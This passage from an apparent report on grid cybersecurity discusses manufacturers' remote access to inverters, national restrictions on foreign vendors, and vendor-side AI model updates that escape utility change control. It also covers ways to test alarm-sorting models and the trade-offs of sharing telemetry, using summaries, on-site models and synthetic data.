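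A manufacturer's ability to change equipment remotely can also be useful. In 2015, the US manufacturer Enphase remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters on the Hawaiian island of Oahu in one day, so that they would stay connected during larger grid disturbances. Sending technicians to each roof would have taken far longer. But a mistaken or malicious update could have reached as many devices just as quickly. An operator who approves every command sent from the control room does not get to approve commands that the manufacturer's server sends to the inverters.

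#### Limits on remote access

Lithuania passed a law in November 2024 that bars companies from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remote access to the control systems of solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts. It took effect for new sites in May 2025, and existing sites had a further year to comply. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if they prevent the manufacturer from accessing the control system. In September 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned organisations about products, including inverters, that send data to China or can be managed from there, but it did not ban them.

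President Trump signed an order on foreign grid equipment on 26 August 2026 (The White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *Grid Security Redux* (2026), the order covers software, maintenance and remote-access services as well as hardware. It could therefore affect a cloud service that monitors a transformer, even if the transformer itself is acceptable.

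The order's ban applies only where the energy secretary finds both a link to a foreign entity of concern and an undue risk, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order 14421* (2026). Mondaq's *Trump Executive Order Targets Foreign-Sourced Bulk-power Equipment, Expands Department Of Energy Authority* (2026) predicts that it will affect Chinese suppliers most. The Department of Energy has 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to propose rules. The order excludes local distribution equipment, so it would have little effect on home inverters. The Federal Communications Commission has taken separate action against foreign-made inverters, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026).

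Restrictions based on a vendor's country reduce the risk that a foreign government will order a shutdown, but they do not prevent an attacker from breaking into a trusted domestic vendor and using its access. Separating telemetry from commands protects against both. In a comment on NERC's cloud project (*2023-09 Comments Received*, 2024), the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams and power plants, recommended using cloud services for monitoring behind one-way links but not for control.

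Equipment also needs to keep working when the vendor's link fails. In February 2022, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines made by Enercon. The turbines kept generating power because their own controllers did not depend on the link.

### When the vendor changes the model

An AI tool may change after an operating organisation has carefully tested and approved it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: a vendor turns on a new feature in a product the utility already uses, an employee connects the tool to a new data source, or a model update changes the recommendation an operator sees. Any of these can happen without going through the utility's process for approving changes.

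NERC standard CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline for each protected system, including its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and to authorise and document changes to that baseline. If a vendor replaces the model on its own servers, the utility's baseline might stay the same. The utility could then have perfect records and still not know that its alarm sorter now ranks a low-voltage alarm below a failed door sensor.

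A better baseline would include the model's version, its standing instructions, its data sources and its permissions. The contract could require the vendor to keep the approved version running until the utility has tested the next one. This only delays the switch, because vendors eventually retire old models.

For the test, the utility could replay past alarms through both versions and have an experienced operator examine the differences. If the new version correctly ranks all of 300 varied urgent alarms, the earlier rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. An average score over all alarms would be less useful, because thousands of correctly sorted routine alarms could hide a few dangerous mistakes. The utility could then run the new version in shadow mode for a few weeks to catch problems that the past alarms did not reveal.

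If a utility withholds telemetry, the vendor cannot check an update against the utility's alarms, so the utility has to do more of the testing itself.

### What less sharing costs

Vendors can find rare faults sooner with data from many customers. Suppose a part fails in one of every 1,000 transformers each year. A utility with 50 transformers would expect one failure in 20 years and learn almost nothing about the warning signs. A vendor with telemetry from 10,000 transformers would see about ten failures a year. If most of its customers stopped sharing, the vendor would take much longer to recognise the pattern and would have fewer examples for training its models.

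Staying out of the cloud can also weaken security. Folkerth says on-premises tools for detecting attacks on computers are becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud-based ones. NERC's guidance on BCSI notes that many vendors are phasing out their on-premises products. A utility that refuses every outside connection may therefore keep its telemetry private but take longer to notice an intruder.

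These costs are a good argument for sharing some telemetry, but a much weaker one for sharing all of it. A vendor looking for failing transformers needs temperatures, loads and the equipment's age, but not the addresses of the control computers or the ability to open a breaker.

#### On-site models

Running the model on the organisation's own computers avoids most of the problems of sharing telemetry, as long as the vendor's technicians do not connect remotely to maintain it. It also lets the organisation decide when the model changes. The German Aerospace Center's satellite agent runs this way, and the utilities in Choi's project prefer this arrangement.

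An organisation that runs models locally has to buy and maintain the computers, and can use only models that those computers can run. When Fiona invented a satellite reading, EUMETSAT's researchers partly blamed its small local model. A small model may be good enough for sorting alarms, and the utility can test this on its own records. For diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, the loss in quality could matter more than the gain in privacy.

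#### Summaries

CISA's guidance favours sending selected features or summaries out of the OT network instead of raw data. This works well if the organisation knows in advance what the vendor needs, but a poor summary can remove the evidence of a fault. If a voltage drops by 20% for ten seconds, the hourly average falls by less than 0.06%, too little to notice. Sending each hour's lowest and highest values with the average would reveal the dip without the need to share every reading.

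The on-site computer could also keep the detailed data for a few weeks. When the vendor sees something odd in a summary, the utility could release the relevant few minutes of readings. This would be slower than continuous sharing, so it suits maintenance better than emergencies.

#### Synthetic data

A vendor can also build and test its tools on synthetic data generated by a simulator or another model. Researchers use artificial grids, such as the 2,000-bus Texas network, partly because real grid models are sensitive. A vendor could use one to check that its alarm sorter handles a line fault properly before any utility shares data.

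Synthetic data, like a simulator, leaves out faults that nobody has foreseen or recorded, so it is a poor substitute for real telemetry for discovering new failures. It may also fail to protect privacy, because a generator trained on real records can reproduce an unusual event closely enough for someone to recognise it. CISA's guidance lists dependence on synthetic data among the risks to manage.

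A utility could combine these methods for the alarm sorter. The vendor would develop the tool on synthetic alarms, and the utility would test it on site against its own alarm history. If the on-site version proved too weak, the utility would send out only coded alarms. It could use its own test to measure how much accuracy it gained by sending data out, then decide whether the gain justified the exposure.
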